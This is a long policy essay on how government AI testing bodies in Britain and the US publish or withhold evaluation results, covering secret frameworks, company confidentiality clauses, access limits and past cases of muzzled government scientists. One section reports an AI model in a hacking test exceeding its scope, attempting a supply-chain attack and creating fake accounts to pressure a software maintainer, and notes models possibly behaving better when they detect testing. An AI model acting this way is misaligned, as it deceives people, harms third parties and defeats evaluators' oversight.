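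An agency barred from publishing could hope mainly for private influence in return, but the centre has a poor record of getting it. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little effect on what happened. The people with influence were a handful of senior officials and business leaders with access to the president.

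In August the centre's parent department, the Department of Commerce, removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that this "eliminates the guardrails against political interference" in the department's scientific data. The department still calls scientific integrity "critical to maintaining the trust of the American people" in the revised order. The change has no known link to AI, and it can't have caused the halt, which came two months earlier. But testers who object to a future halt can no longer cite the ban.

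### The unreleased testing framework

The June order also required rules for the new voluntary tests. CBS News (2026) reported that the administration finalised these rules in August but had not released them by 10 September.

Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend than keeping a test result secret, because an attacker can use a result to choose a model. The framework presumably covers which models the government tests, who tests them, and what happens if a model does badly. Some of this might be sensitive, since a company that knows the exact threshold can train its model to stay just under it. That would justify blacking out the thresholds and publishing the rest.

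Protect Democracy, one of the groups that had objected to the proposed nondisclosure form for federal staff, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, reported the allegation that officials could use the framework to hide manipulation and corruption. No evidence of this has emerged, but the worry is that outsiders couldn't detect it. If officials can delay one company's model and readily approve a rival's, and the criteria are secret, the delayed company can't show that it was treated unfairly.

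The government responded quickly with 132 pages of records from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows page after page of grey boxes. Marcus could learn little more than that the head of the office, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

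The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director then wrote to Protect Democracy that it would not produce key documents. Cairncross, who reportedly helped order the June halt, runs that office. The refusal may be lawful, because the Act lets agencies withhold classified material and some internal deliberations. A judge can check whether those exemptions apply, but this could take months, and the government can use the framework in the meantime.

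### What is on the record

The evidence for these episodes varies a lot in quality.

| Episode | On the record | From unnamed sources only |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's red-teaming report | A participant wrote that it never came out | The wish to avoid a clash with the new administration |
| The June 2026 halt | Two members of Congress asked about it, and the White House did not deny it in its statement | The order to stop, who gave it and why |
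| Reporting to the White House | The White House did not answer questions about it | The request itself |
| The testing framework | Almost fully redacted pages and a letter refusing key documents | Nothing essential |

The evidence for the halt is narrower than it looks. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, notes that the Journal cited several people familiar with the matter, which is stronger than a single source. But Hsiao and Gizmodo were both summarising the Journal. Budd referred to "reports" and cited the Journal in a footnote, and Khanna cited the Journal and Transformer. All five accounts, including the Journal's own, may therefore rest on the same set of anonymous interviews.

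The story is still probably true. The centre's public assessments of American models stopped, as we would expect if it were, and a Republican senator took it seriously enough to write to the White House. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt by 1 September, and the department doesn't appear to have published an answer. If the story were false, the administration could easily have issued a one-line denial.

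### The security argument and the reply

The administration has said little in defence of the halt, so the best argument for it has to come partly from the June order. The order's stated aims include protecting American technology from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A public ranking of models by hacking ability would show a foreign intelligence service which one to steal. The NSA may also know of an attack in progress, unknown to the centre's staff, that makes a harmless-looking score sensitive. Because several agencies are testing the same models, it is reasonable to want one rule on publication before anyone publishes more.

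Budd praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with the data that models learn from. But he still asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on the centre's findings and businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna wanted the missing findings for much the same reason, so requests have come from both parties.

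The security argument is strongest for an unreleased model like the one in the hospital case, where a warning could reveal both the product and a weakness the company hasn't fixed. It is weak for a model that anyone can already buy, because criminals can find out how well it hacks, usually by trying it, while a hospital lacks the time and staff to do so. An official could treat the two kinds of model differently by delaying some reports and cutting others, but the reported order didn't distinguish between them.

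The Journal also described a pause in publishing that would last while agencies carried out the executive order. The agencies finished the testing framework in August, but the Associated Press found that the centre's research was still unpublished in November. The classified benchmarks may be taking longer. No government official has given a date or condition for ending the pause.

Much of the information still becomes public because Britain publishes it. AISI released Mythos's hacking scores in April, and in November its directors published test results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The White House has asked to test models before Britain does, which could change this. For now, an American hospital that wants a government assessment of an American model has to rely on Britain's.

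## What agreements with AI companies keep confidential

AISI can tell a hospital about an American model only if an American company provides it, and the terms for doing so are mostly secret. Britain has published three short memoranda with AI companies. The US centre doesn't appear to have published the text of any agreement. None of the public text covers whether the company can check, delay or stop a report, which is the point that matters most for a warning.

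### What is public

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, but usually neither can enforce it in court. Britain's three agreements with AI companies are of this kind. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was AISI's parent department at the time, signed all three.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has a single sentence about AISI, on continuing its research with the company. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser still, and says only that cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific. It promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models for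 36 months, along with information about signs of accelerating progress and emerging security risks.

All three agreements are mainly about industrial policy, such as AI in public services and support for British science. They are also explicitly voluntary and not legally binding, so a company could stop sharing models without breaching a legally enforceable obligation.

The memoranda also state that they don't affect any binding agreements. Separate contracts could therefore impose enforceable duties of confidentiality, but this clause doesn't show what any such contracts contain or whether every company has one. AISI has said that it restricts proprietary information, but not what it has promised or to whom.

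AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Google DeepMind will have a say over those publications because a co-author can refuse to sign. But the first topics are how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy. Whether the company has a similar say over tests of its own models isn't public.

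NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These were also memoranda, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted them with a proposed Californian law that would have penalised companies for violations. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told the news site Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The terms have therefore changed at least once, and neither version is public.

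| Company | With Britain | With the US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published memorandum, February 2025, not binding | Memorandum since 2024, later updated, text unpublished |
| OpenAI | Published memorandum, July 2025, not binding | Memorandum since 2024, later updated, text unpublished |
| Google DeepMind | Published memorandum, December 2025, not binding | Agreement announced May 2026, text unpublished |
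| Microsoft | No published memorandum known | Agreement announced May 2026, text unpublished |
| xAI | No published memorandum known | Agreement announced May 2026, text unpublished |

Slightly more is known about who sees the results inside government. At the US centre, evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security. AISI shared its findings on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its US counterpart in 2024, according to SC Media, so officials in different countries can evidently share results without giving them to outside organisations such as hospitals.

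Freedom of information requests might not help much, because the laws in both countries have exemptions for confidential commercial information. The case for keeping a model's design secret is good, but it is much weaker for a clause such as "the company has ten days to comment on a draft", which reveals nothing about how any model works. Readers who can't see that clause can't tell whether the company had a chance to remove something from a reassuring report.

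### Clauses that could affect a warning

Agreements between companies and outside testers can contain several kinds of clause that limit publication. It isn't known which of these AISI or the US centre has accepted, but the hospital case suggests what each would do.

Almost any agreement of this kind would have a confidentiality clause, and its effect depends on how it defines confidential information. A narrow definition covers what the company supplies, such as documents and passwords. A broad one also covers anything the testers learn from the model. Under the narrow version, AISI could publish "seven out of ten" while hiding how the company built the model. Under the broad version, the score itself belongs to the company's secrets. The clause may also expire when the model goes on sale, in which case it delays the warning by up to five weeks but doesn't bury it. (American testers face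 the Trade Secrets Act as well, whatever the agreement says.)

A right to check facts is easier to defend. The company might point out that AISI tested an early version and that the version it plans to sell behaves differently, which would be useful to know before warning hospitals. But this right becomes a problem if the company can also use it to dispute emphasis. A company could reasonably call "took over a hospital network" inaccurate because the network was simulated, but the evaluators would then be negotiating their wording with the company whose model they are meant to be testing.

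Advance notice gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. Security researchers commonly give software companies such notice. But the length of notice matters a lot when launch is only five weeks away. If AISI finished its report at the end of the fourth week, seven days' notice would allow publication on launch day. Thirty days' notice would delay publication until more than three weeks after launch, when hospitals might already be under attack.

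A clause requiring the company's consent to publication gives the company a veto. Lawyers often soften such clauses by adding that the company may not withhold consent unreasonably. That would help AISI only if it were willing to take a company to court while hoping to test its next model. The company may not even need to use its veto, because evaluators will learn which sentences it objects to and stop writing them.

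A finding is harder to use if it can be published only without the model's name. Hospitals could still learn that a model with this ability exists and tighten their defences, but they couldn't check whether a supplier uses it, and customers couldn't avoid it. Every other company would come under some suspicion, which seems unfair to those whose models did well. AISI has published results under a code name, DERWENT, though it isn't publicly known whether an agreement required this.

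These clauses can be combined with an exception for serious and imminent danger. Such an exception would probably help the hospital more than any change to the notice period. No one has said publicly that any current agreement contains one.

### Why companies limit what testers see

An agreement can also weaken a warning much earlier, by limiting what the testers are able to find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about the model, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

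- At the first level, testers can put questions to the model and read its answers, with little documentation.
- At the second, they can see some of its inner workings, retrain it on their own data, and read much more about how the company built and tested it.
- At the third, they can inspect and change its internals and read the company's full internal test reports.

The deeper levels of access make rare, dangerous answers easier to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every thousand attempts, often enough to appear constantly in a product with millions of users. A tester who can only ask questions, and asks 100 times, has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. At the second level, the tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and could spot the answer in a single attempt.

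Testing time is just as important. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is less than AISI's early plan allowed even for its quick automated tests. If testers lack the time to make a finding, nobody has to suppress it. Unless the report states how long testing lasted, readers cannot tell whether "AISI found no serious danger" is based on four days of testing or four weeks.

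The companies have real reasons for caution. A skilled outsider can use the probabilities from the second level to work out parts of a model's design, including its size. Testers who retrain a model may produce a method for making it dangerous that a thief could use. People who test models for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Every test also takes time from employees who are trying to launch a product.

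*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, covers the security side of this in more detail. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and lists seven risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access left on by mistake after the test. Its proposed remedies are mostly ordinary security practice, such as giving testers only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. Google supported the project, which covered independent evaluators, not government bodies, so its risk ratings may not fully apply to AISI.

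Government testers can have accidents too. AISI discovered its July 2026 incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI reported that it contained the problem within about an hour, but a company reading the report could reasonably ask for tighter controls before sending its next model.

Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks a company takes in giving access, since the public could learn of worrying behaviour by its model. The same information would warn a hospital that uses the model. A contract that protects "sensitive information" without defining it protects the company from embarrassment as well as theft, though only the risk of theft gives the government much reason to help.

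Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could remove sensitive details from their internal test reports before sharing them, or share more under a non-disclosure agreement. Testers learn less from the edited reports than they would under an agreement, but they can be freer to repeat what they learn. An evaluation body that mainly advises ministers might sensibly prefer the agreement, while one that exists to warn the public should probably push for edited reports, at least for some of its work.

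### Two accounts of the same test

If a government body doesn't publish its results, the company's system card may be the only public record of the test. The company then decides how much to write about the test, where to put it and what to compare the results with. For example, it can put a result beside a paragraph about new safeguards or 80 pages after it. The evaluators may see the draft and may object to it, but it isn't publicly known whether they have a right to do either.

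Readers usually cannot check a company's account of a government test against the government's version, because there is none. An exception came on 23 October 2026, when Anthropic and AISI each published an account of why Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved in AISI's July hacking test. Anthropic's was a research post, not a system card, but it shows the kind of choices a company makes when describing such a test in its own words.

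The first paragraph of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes "concerning behavior" and "unsanctioned actions" (actions beyond the test's intended scope) that affected real people and organisations. It also mentions that AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, which was AISI's standard practice at the time "but is no longer". AISI (2026) opens with more specific details, reporting that in the most severe case the model attempted a supply-chain attack (slipping harmful code into software that other people will install). The model submitted the code, then created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting it. AISI adds that no real-world harm resulted.

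Both openings are accurate, and the detail about the internet connection is relevant. But a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would learn from Anthropic's version only that something had gone wrong in a British test, and from AISI's that a model had invented people to deceive someone.

On at least one point, Anthropic published a less flattering figure than AISI did. AISI's August announcement said that agents had taken unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs across several models, or about 8 percent. The opening paragraph of Anthropic's post gave the figure for its own model, which was 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 percent. If the two documents count the same runs, all the other models together did this only once in 79 runs.

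XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two also disagree about why newer models behaved better, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Training may have improved, or the newer models may more often realise they are being tested. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the newer models, since good behaviour that depends on noticing the test may not last outside it. With only a system card to go on, the public would probably have heard one explanation and not known that the evaluators disputed it.

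AISI had already named the model in August, so Anthropic couldn't have kept the incident secret in October. But the company would receive the hospital result privately and be free to describe it first.

### The models AISI didn't get

Pre-release testing has depended on goodwill from the start. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, Sunak announced that governments and leading companies had agreed to test new models together before release, but nobody published the details. Two years later, there was still no rulebook requiring AI developers to share their models, as Hersey (2025) pointed out in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*. The arrangement changed quickly for AISI in autumn 2026.

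Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that the company offered the model, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. American testing bodies had access and AISI did not. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, cites a Financial Times story that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to include international partners "as quickly as possible".

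This wording suggests Washington had some control over who got the model, but it doesn't show who decided to leave AISI out. The administration had already imposed an export ban on earlier Anthropic models that summer. By July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

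In the same week, however, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, and the Cabinet Office was quick to mention this when reporters asked about Anthropic. At Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the withheld model. AJ Bell reported that Burnham agreed AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help to keep people safer. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that others feared only Washington would end up reviewing the most advanced models.

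On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interprets the request as covering the models released that week. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

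Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. According to the summary in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before American companies shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable concern, because if a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, the US government will want to fix them before more people have access to the model, and sharing it with even a close ally adds another place from which it could leak.

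The official also said that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This claim is hard to assess. AISI had tested Astra before its release three weeks earlier, which fits the policy only if the Americans had already finished with it.

AISI would have lost time by going second, even if the companies eventually shared everything. In the hospital case, if the US centre took three of the five weeks, AISI would have two left. It could run its quick tests but would have to choose between confirming the result and writing it up.

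The administration then reversed its request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news and noted that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately commented. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its access to models before release and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to achieve this. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change himself.

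Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but he wouldn't promise that this would last. He told Bloomberg that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In late November AISI's directors published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the institute had that model by then, though it may have tested it only after release.

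### Whether AISI paid for publishing

This sequence may be connected to AISI's publications. On 4 August the institute publicly reported that Mythos 5 had attacked real people. Four weeks later, Anthropic launched the next version without letting AISI test it. The White House office that made the September request also reportedly helped stop the US centre from publishing in June, and AISI was by then the main government source of test results on American models.

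None of the press accounts above makes this connection, and there is little evidence for it. AISI's August report also named an OpenAI model, yet OpenAI handed over Astra a month later. Anthropic published its own analysis alongside AISI's in October, which a company trying to punish the institute would be unlikely to do. The White House request applied to both companies and followed months of American attempts to control who could use these models. If the administration was trying to silence AISI, it gave up within about three weeks.

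AISI's staff learned in September that they could lose access without any breach of contract, and they can't have known then that it would come back. A team in that position might well soften its next report, even if nobody asked it to and the earlier report had nothing to do with the loss.

### When a warning is worth the risk

A rough calculation can show how much weight this fear deserves. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a finding carries a 25 percent chance that the company refuses to share its next four models. On average, publishing would then leave one model untested (0.25 × 4 = 1).

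AISI should then publish if the warning does more good than one average test. Most tests probably find nothing urgent, so a serious warning should easily do more good than that. Suppose telling hospitals about the attack is worth six average tests, beyond what the company's private fix achieves. Publishing a minor weakness might be worth only half a test.

| Finding | Benefit of publishing, in average tests | Chance of losing access | Models lost | Expected cost | Better choice |
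|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor weakness | 0.5 | 25% | 4 | 1 | Hold back |
| Hospital result | 6 | 25% | 4 | 1 | Publish |
| Hospital result, furious company | 6 | 80% | 10 | 8 | Hold back |
| Minor weakness, legal right of access | 0.5 | 5% | 4 | 0.2 | Publish |

The third row is the worrying one, because the findings the public most needs are also the most likely to anger a company. An agency that follows this calculation might publish its moderately bad news and withhold the worst.

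But the third row probably overstates the loss, because it counts each lost test at full value, and part of that value comes from AISI's willingness to publish what it finds. If AISI would also stay silent about the next alarming result, future tests would lead only to private fixes and private advice. If that halves their value, the expected loss falls from eight to four, and publishing is again the better choice. Staying silent to protect access makes sense as long as AISI eventually publishes what that access lets it find.

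AISI can also lower the risk without staying silent. It could give the company a week's notice, leave out the method of attack, or wait for launch day. Each option makes the warning a little less useful but is better for hospitals than never publishing the finding.

Nothing public suggests that the true figure is as high as 25 percent. AISI has tested more than 30 systems and published some harsh findings, and no company is confirmed to have cut off access in response. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because AISI chooses what to publish and may have avoided retaliation by withholding findings that would have provoked it.

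A legal right of access removes most of the threat. A company that must hand over its models can still be slow and unhelpful, so the last row of the table keeps a 5 percent chance of losing access. Even with legal powers, an agency can depend on the firms it oversees, as the US Food and Drug Administration depends on drug makers for data. But at a 5 percent risk, even the minor weakness is worth publishing. The EU's AI Office has a legal right of access, and Britain could create one by statute.

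However, a British law might not have got AISI the model it missed in September, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. Laws of this kind usually apply to products that a company sells or supplies in the country, so they would not cover a model that no one in Britain can use, even if it can attack a British hospital from abroad.

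## Past cases: government scientists kept from speaking

Outsiders can't yet compare what AI evaluators wanted to publish with what their agencies released. They can do this for several older science agencies, because investigators or journalists later obtained the drafts and emails. Those records are good evidence of how interference works but weaker evidence of how much damage it does, partly because most of the scientists involved studied subjects such as climate, wildlife and disease, on which researchers elsewhere also had data.

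### NASA's climate scientists

In December 2005, James Hansen, who ran NASA's climate laboratory in New York, told a conference that two to three degrees of warming could raise sea level by 25 metres. He said he was giving his own views. The same day, his laboratory posted figures that put 2005 on course to be the warmest year in a century. Television and newspapers picked up the story, and NASA's press officials in Washington were furious that nobody had prepared them for it. They told the laboratory to get approval for every interview and web posting, and made it take the figures offline for about a day.

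National Public Radio (NPR) had meanwhile asked to interview Hansen. The press office offered his managers instead, neither of whom wanted to do it, and NPR declined. One press officer warned of "dire consequences" if Hansen took part. NASA's written rules gave journalists direct access to its officials, but the press office relied on a spoken rule, a "right of first refusal" that let managers take an interview in a scientist's place. The office was partly worried that Hansen would talk about policy as well as science.

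Hansen took his complaint to The New York Times, which published it in January 2006, and 14 senators later asked for an investigation. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) drew on 59 witnesses and more than 10,000 pages of documents. The investigators found that from autumn 2004 to early 2006, the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science. Press officials blamed badly written drafts, but the investigators found political interference the more persuasive explanation. Climate press releases fell from 48 in 2004 to 12 in 2005, while NASA's total releases fell only from 734 to 681.

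One edit closely resembles the hypothetical press officer's rewrite of the hospital report. A scientist wanted a 2005 NASA press release to open by saying that the Antarctic ozone hole was larger than the year before and the fifth largest on record. NASA issued a version that described the hole as "smaller than in previous years". The NASA Office of Inspector General accepted that this was technically correct, but journalists then asked the scientist why the hole was shrinking, which his own study contradicted.

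Press officials also delayed a press conference on air pollution from October to December 2004, after the presidential election. Three people who had been on a conference call about it told investigators that the head of public affairs didn't want it held before the vote. The investigators could confirm only one outright refusal to publish a release, in 2003. That release was about how leaks from hydrogen fuel cells might thin the ozone layer. The California Institute of Technology, NASA's partner in the research, put out its own release the same day.

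The investigation also found a case of self-censorship, which is rarely documented. In 2005 a scientist and a local press officer wrote a deliberately mild draft about shrinking Arctic sea ice because they expected trouble from headquarters. A press official still added phrases such as "it could grow back thicker", and by the time scientists had restored the text, NASA had missed its deadline. The University of Colorado, whose researchers had worked on the study, announced the result instead.

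Some of the changes had innocent explanations. NASA scientists at headquarters made a few of the edits, and one career press officer said researchers sometimes exaggerated to attract attention. The investigators found no credible evidence that the White House or NASA's leaders had ordered any of this, although the White House science office never granted the extra interviews they requested.

The research itself still came out. In a separate audit, none of 287 NASA authors knew of managers suppressing anyone's research. The attempt to restrain Hansen mostly failed, since he gave about 20 interviews between December 2005 and February 2006, eventually including one to NPR.

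NASA's leaders at first accepted that a 24-year-old press officer had acted on his own in turning NPR down. The NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that his boss had most probably ordered it. The boss had denied receiving an email that recorded instructions to monitor Hansen, but investigators found it on his computer. NASA issued new media rules in March 2006, two months after the newspaper story.

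This kind of editing could easily happen at AISI or the US centre. But NASA's scientists were in a stronger position, because a statute required the agency to give its results "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination", whereas AISI has promised to publish only a selection of its results. NASA's scientists also had university partners who could publish when the agency wouldn't.

### Canada's approval rules

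In 2007 Canada's environment ministry, Environment Canada, began routing press calls through its headquarters. Quinn (2010) explained in *Media Relations Protocol*, a set of slides for senior managers, that interviews sometimes surprised the minister and that the ministry needed "one voice". Headquarters could let a scientist reply with "approved lines", reply itself, or pass the call to the minister's office. Scientists could not offer personal opinions on policy or "speculate about events", a rule that would be awkward for anyone whose job is to assess risk. Quinn also wrote that scientists would "still be encouraged" to discuss their results.

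A ministry employee later leaked an internal analysis of the new rules' effects. According to Global News' *Climate-change scientists feel ‘muzzled’ by Ottawa*, four prominent climate scientists appeared in 99 newspaper clippings in the first nine months of 2007 and only 12 in the same months of 2008. According to the analysis, climate coverage fell by more than 80 percent because of the rules.

This probably overstates their effect, because the United Nations climate panel published a major assessment in 2007 and there was an unusual amount of climate news that year. But the scientists had also noticed fewer calls from journalists with same-day deadlines, as slow approval would cause. The ministry replied that it had responded to 254 climate requests in 2008 and 428 in 2009, but those figures don't show how many callers got to speak to a scientist.

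In 2013 Environment Canada refused 22 percent of requests to interview its scientists, according to a ministry letter to staff cited in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Environment Canada Denied 22% of Requests for Scientist Interviews in 2013*. That figure may understate the problem because it leaves out reporters who had stopped asking.

The best-known individual case is that of Kristi Miller, a geneticist at the fisheries ministry. In January 2011 she published a paper in *Science* suggesting that a virus might be killing sockeye salmon on their way to spawn. The Scientist's *Canadian government silences scientist* reports that the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, refused to let her give interviews or let the ministry issue a press release. The government's reason was that Miller was involved in a judicial inquiry into the salmon decline. That is a more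 legitimate reason than avoiding embarrassment, but university scientists involved in the inquiry could talk to the press. Few people could explain the published paper, and officials referred journalists to Miller's co-authors, who weren't specialists in the genetics.

A law clinic and a campaign group complained to Canada's information commissioner, Suzanne Legault, whose office oversees access to government records. She investigated from March 2013 to February 2018. Her main finding, published in her office's *2017-2018 Annexes*, was that the written media policies were acceptable but officials had not applied them in a way that met the public's need for information. Her staff also observed fear among the public servants they dealt with, which matched the results of a large union survey.

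Legault faulted six of the seven bodies she examined and cleared the defence ministry, according to National Observer's *Harper government broke its own rules by muzzling scientists, investigation finds*. The same article quotes a former spokesman for a Conservative minister as saying he "literally had to fight" civil servants when he wanted a scientist to speak to the press. His party stood to benefit from this claim, but it is still plausible that some officials were more cautious than their ministers required, since a strict approval system gives them reason to be.

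Voters had removed Stephen Harper's Conservative government in October 2015, long before Legault reported. That November, the new minister announced that government scientists could "speak freely about their work" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Statement from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Economic Development*, 2015). A later policy let them do so officially without special designation, according to a speech the science minister gave in Parliament, recorded by openparliament.ca. Legault complained that ministers had made "no firm commitments" to carry out her other recommendations, and some managers reportedly still acted as if the old rules applied.

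Of these cases, Canada's rules most resemble the British requirement that ministers authorise press contact. Canada's written rules for scientists were also fairly generous, so AISI's promise that researchers can publish and collaborate externally is little guide to how often managers say yes. But Miller's data were already in a journal when officials stopped her interviews. If managers refused to let an AISI tester give an interview about the hospital result, journalists would have no published paper to read.

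### David Nutt and British drugs policy

David Nutt's case was about opinions that had become public. He was a professor of psychopharmacology who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of outside experts that advises British ministers. The council had recommended leaving cannabis in class C, the least serious legal category, but the government moved it up to class B.

Nutt kept criticising the decision. In a lecture at King's College London, he described the risk of psychotic illness from smoking cannabis as "relatively small", according to *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009). The previous home secretary had reprimanded him for earlier remarks. On 30 October 2009, her successor, Alan Johnson, said he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's advice and dismissed him.

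In his letter, quoted in The Independent's *Sacked*, Johnson wrote that the government's messages on drugs had to be clear and that an adviser should do nothing to undermine public understanding of them. He didn't accuse Nutt of leaking anything. He later argued publicly that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. The Conservative opposition agreed with the dismissal.

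Johnson's argument has some merit. Ministers were entitled to reject the council's advice, and an outside adviser who campaigns in public can lose ministers' trust, just as a civil servant can. Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009) defended the dismissal by pointing to what Nutt had agreed to when he became the council's chair. The think tank saw no suppression of his freedom of expression. But the size of a health risk is a question of fact, and an adviser who has to avoid unsettling the government's message can't correct ministers when they get such a fact wrong.

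Two members of the council resigned within days, and the government ordered an inquiry into how the council should operate (Corbyn, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*, 2009). The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee obtained and published Johnson's explanation (UK Parliament, *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt*, 2009). It also asked Nutt and two government chief scientists for their accounts. In December the committee focused on general principles for scientific advice, which it wanted ministers to add to the Ministerial Code (UK Parliament, *Report on independent scientific advice to government*, 2009).

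Chemistry World reported that the government's first draft of those principles alarmed scientists because it seemed to take away advisers' academic freedom. The final version supported that freedom instead. At its launch, the science minister, Lord Drayson, said that people who volunteer to advise government need to know "their academic freedom will be respected", according to the British Ecological Society's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*.

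That promise doesn't extend to AISI's staff. The UK Government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) apply to independent advisers and explicitly exclude employed advisers, departmental chief scientists and other civil servants. The AISI researcher who drafted the post calling for a pause in AI training therefore could not rely on them, though an outside professor on an AI advisory committee could.

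Nutt also had much less to lose than a civil servant. He lost an unpaid post and kept his university career. The following year he and his colleagues published a ranking of drug harms in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, which they could do because the Home Office doesn't control the evidence on drugs. An evaluator who loses a job at AISI loses both the salary and the access to unreleased models needed to produce more evidence.

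### The Hurricane Dorian statement

On 1 September 2019 President Trump posted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit hard by Hurricane Dorian. Worried residents were contacting the National Weather Service office in Birmingham. About 20 minutes after the post, its forecasters correctly announced that the state would see no impact from the storm.

Five days later the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued an unsigned statement criticising the forecasters for speaking "in absolute terms". There was a little truth in this, because earlier forecasts had shown a small chance of strong winds in part of Alabama. But the forecast had changed by then, and NOAA hadn't consulted the Birmingham office about the statement. NOAA's scientific integrity policy was supposed to prevent such conduct.

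The dispute was public from the start, and the reviews mostly established who had done what. The inspector general of the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent department, obtained an email in which the acting White House chief of staff told the commerce secretary that the president wanted a correction or an explanation. The inspector general criticised the department for a flawed process that discredited its own forecasters and might make them hesitate to issue future safety messages. A panel from the National Academy of Public Administration found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and a senior communications official had breached the integrity policy. Jacobs stayed in his post until the administration ended, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him as NOAA's permanent head.

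The forecasters in this case had issued a reassurance, not a warning, and their superiors made the danger sound greater than it was. By the time NOAA criticised the forecasters, the storm was off North Carolina and people in Alabama no longer had to decide how to respond to it. In the longer term, the episode might make people trust forecasts less, but neither review measured whether it did.

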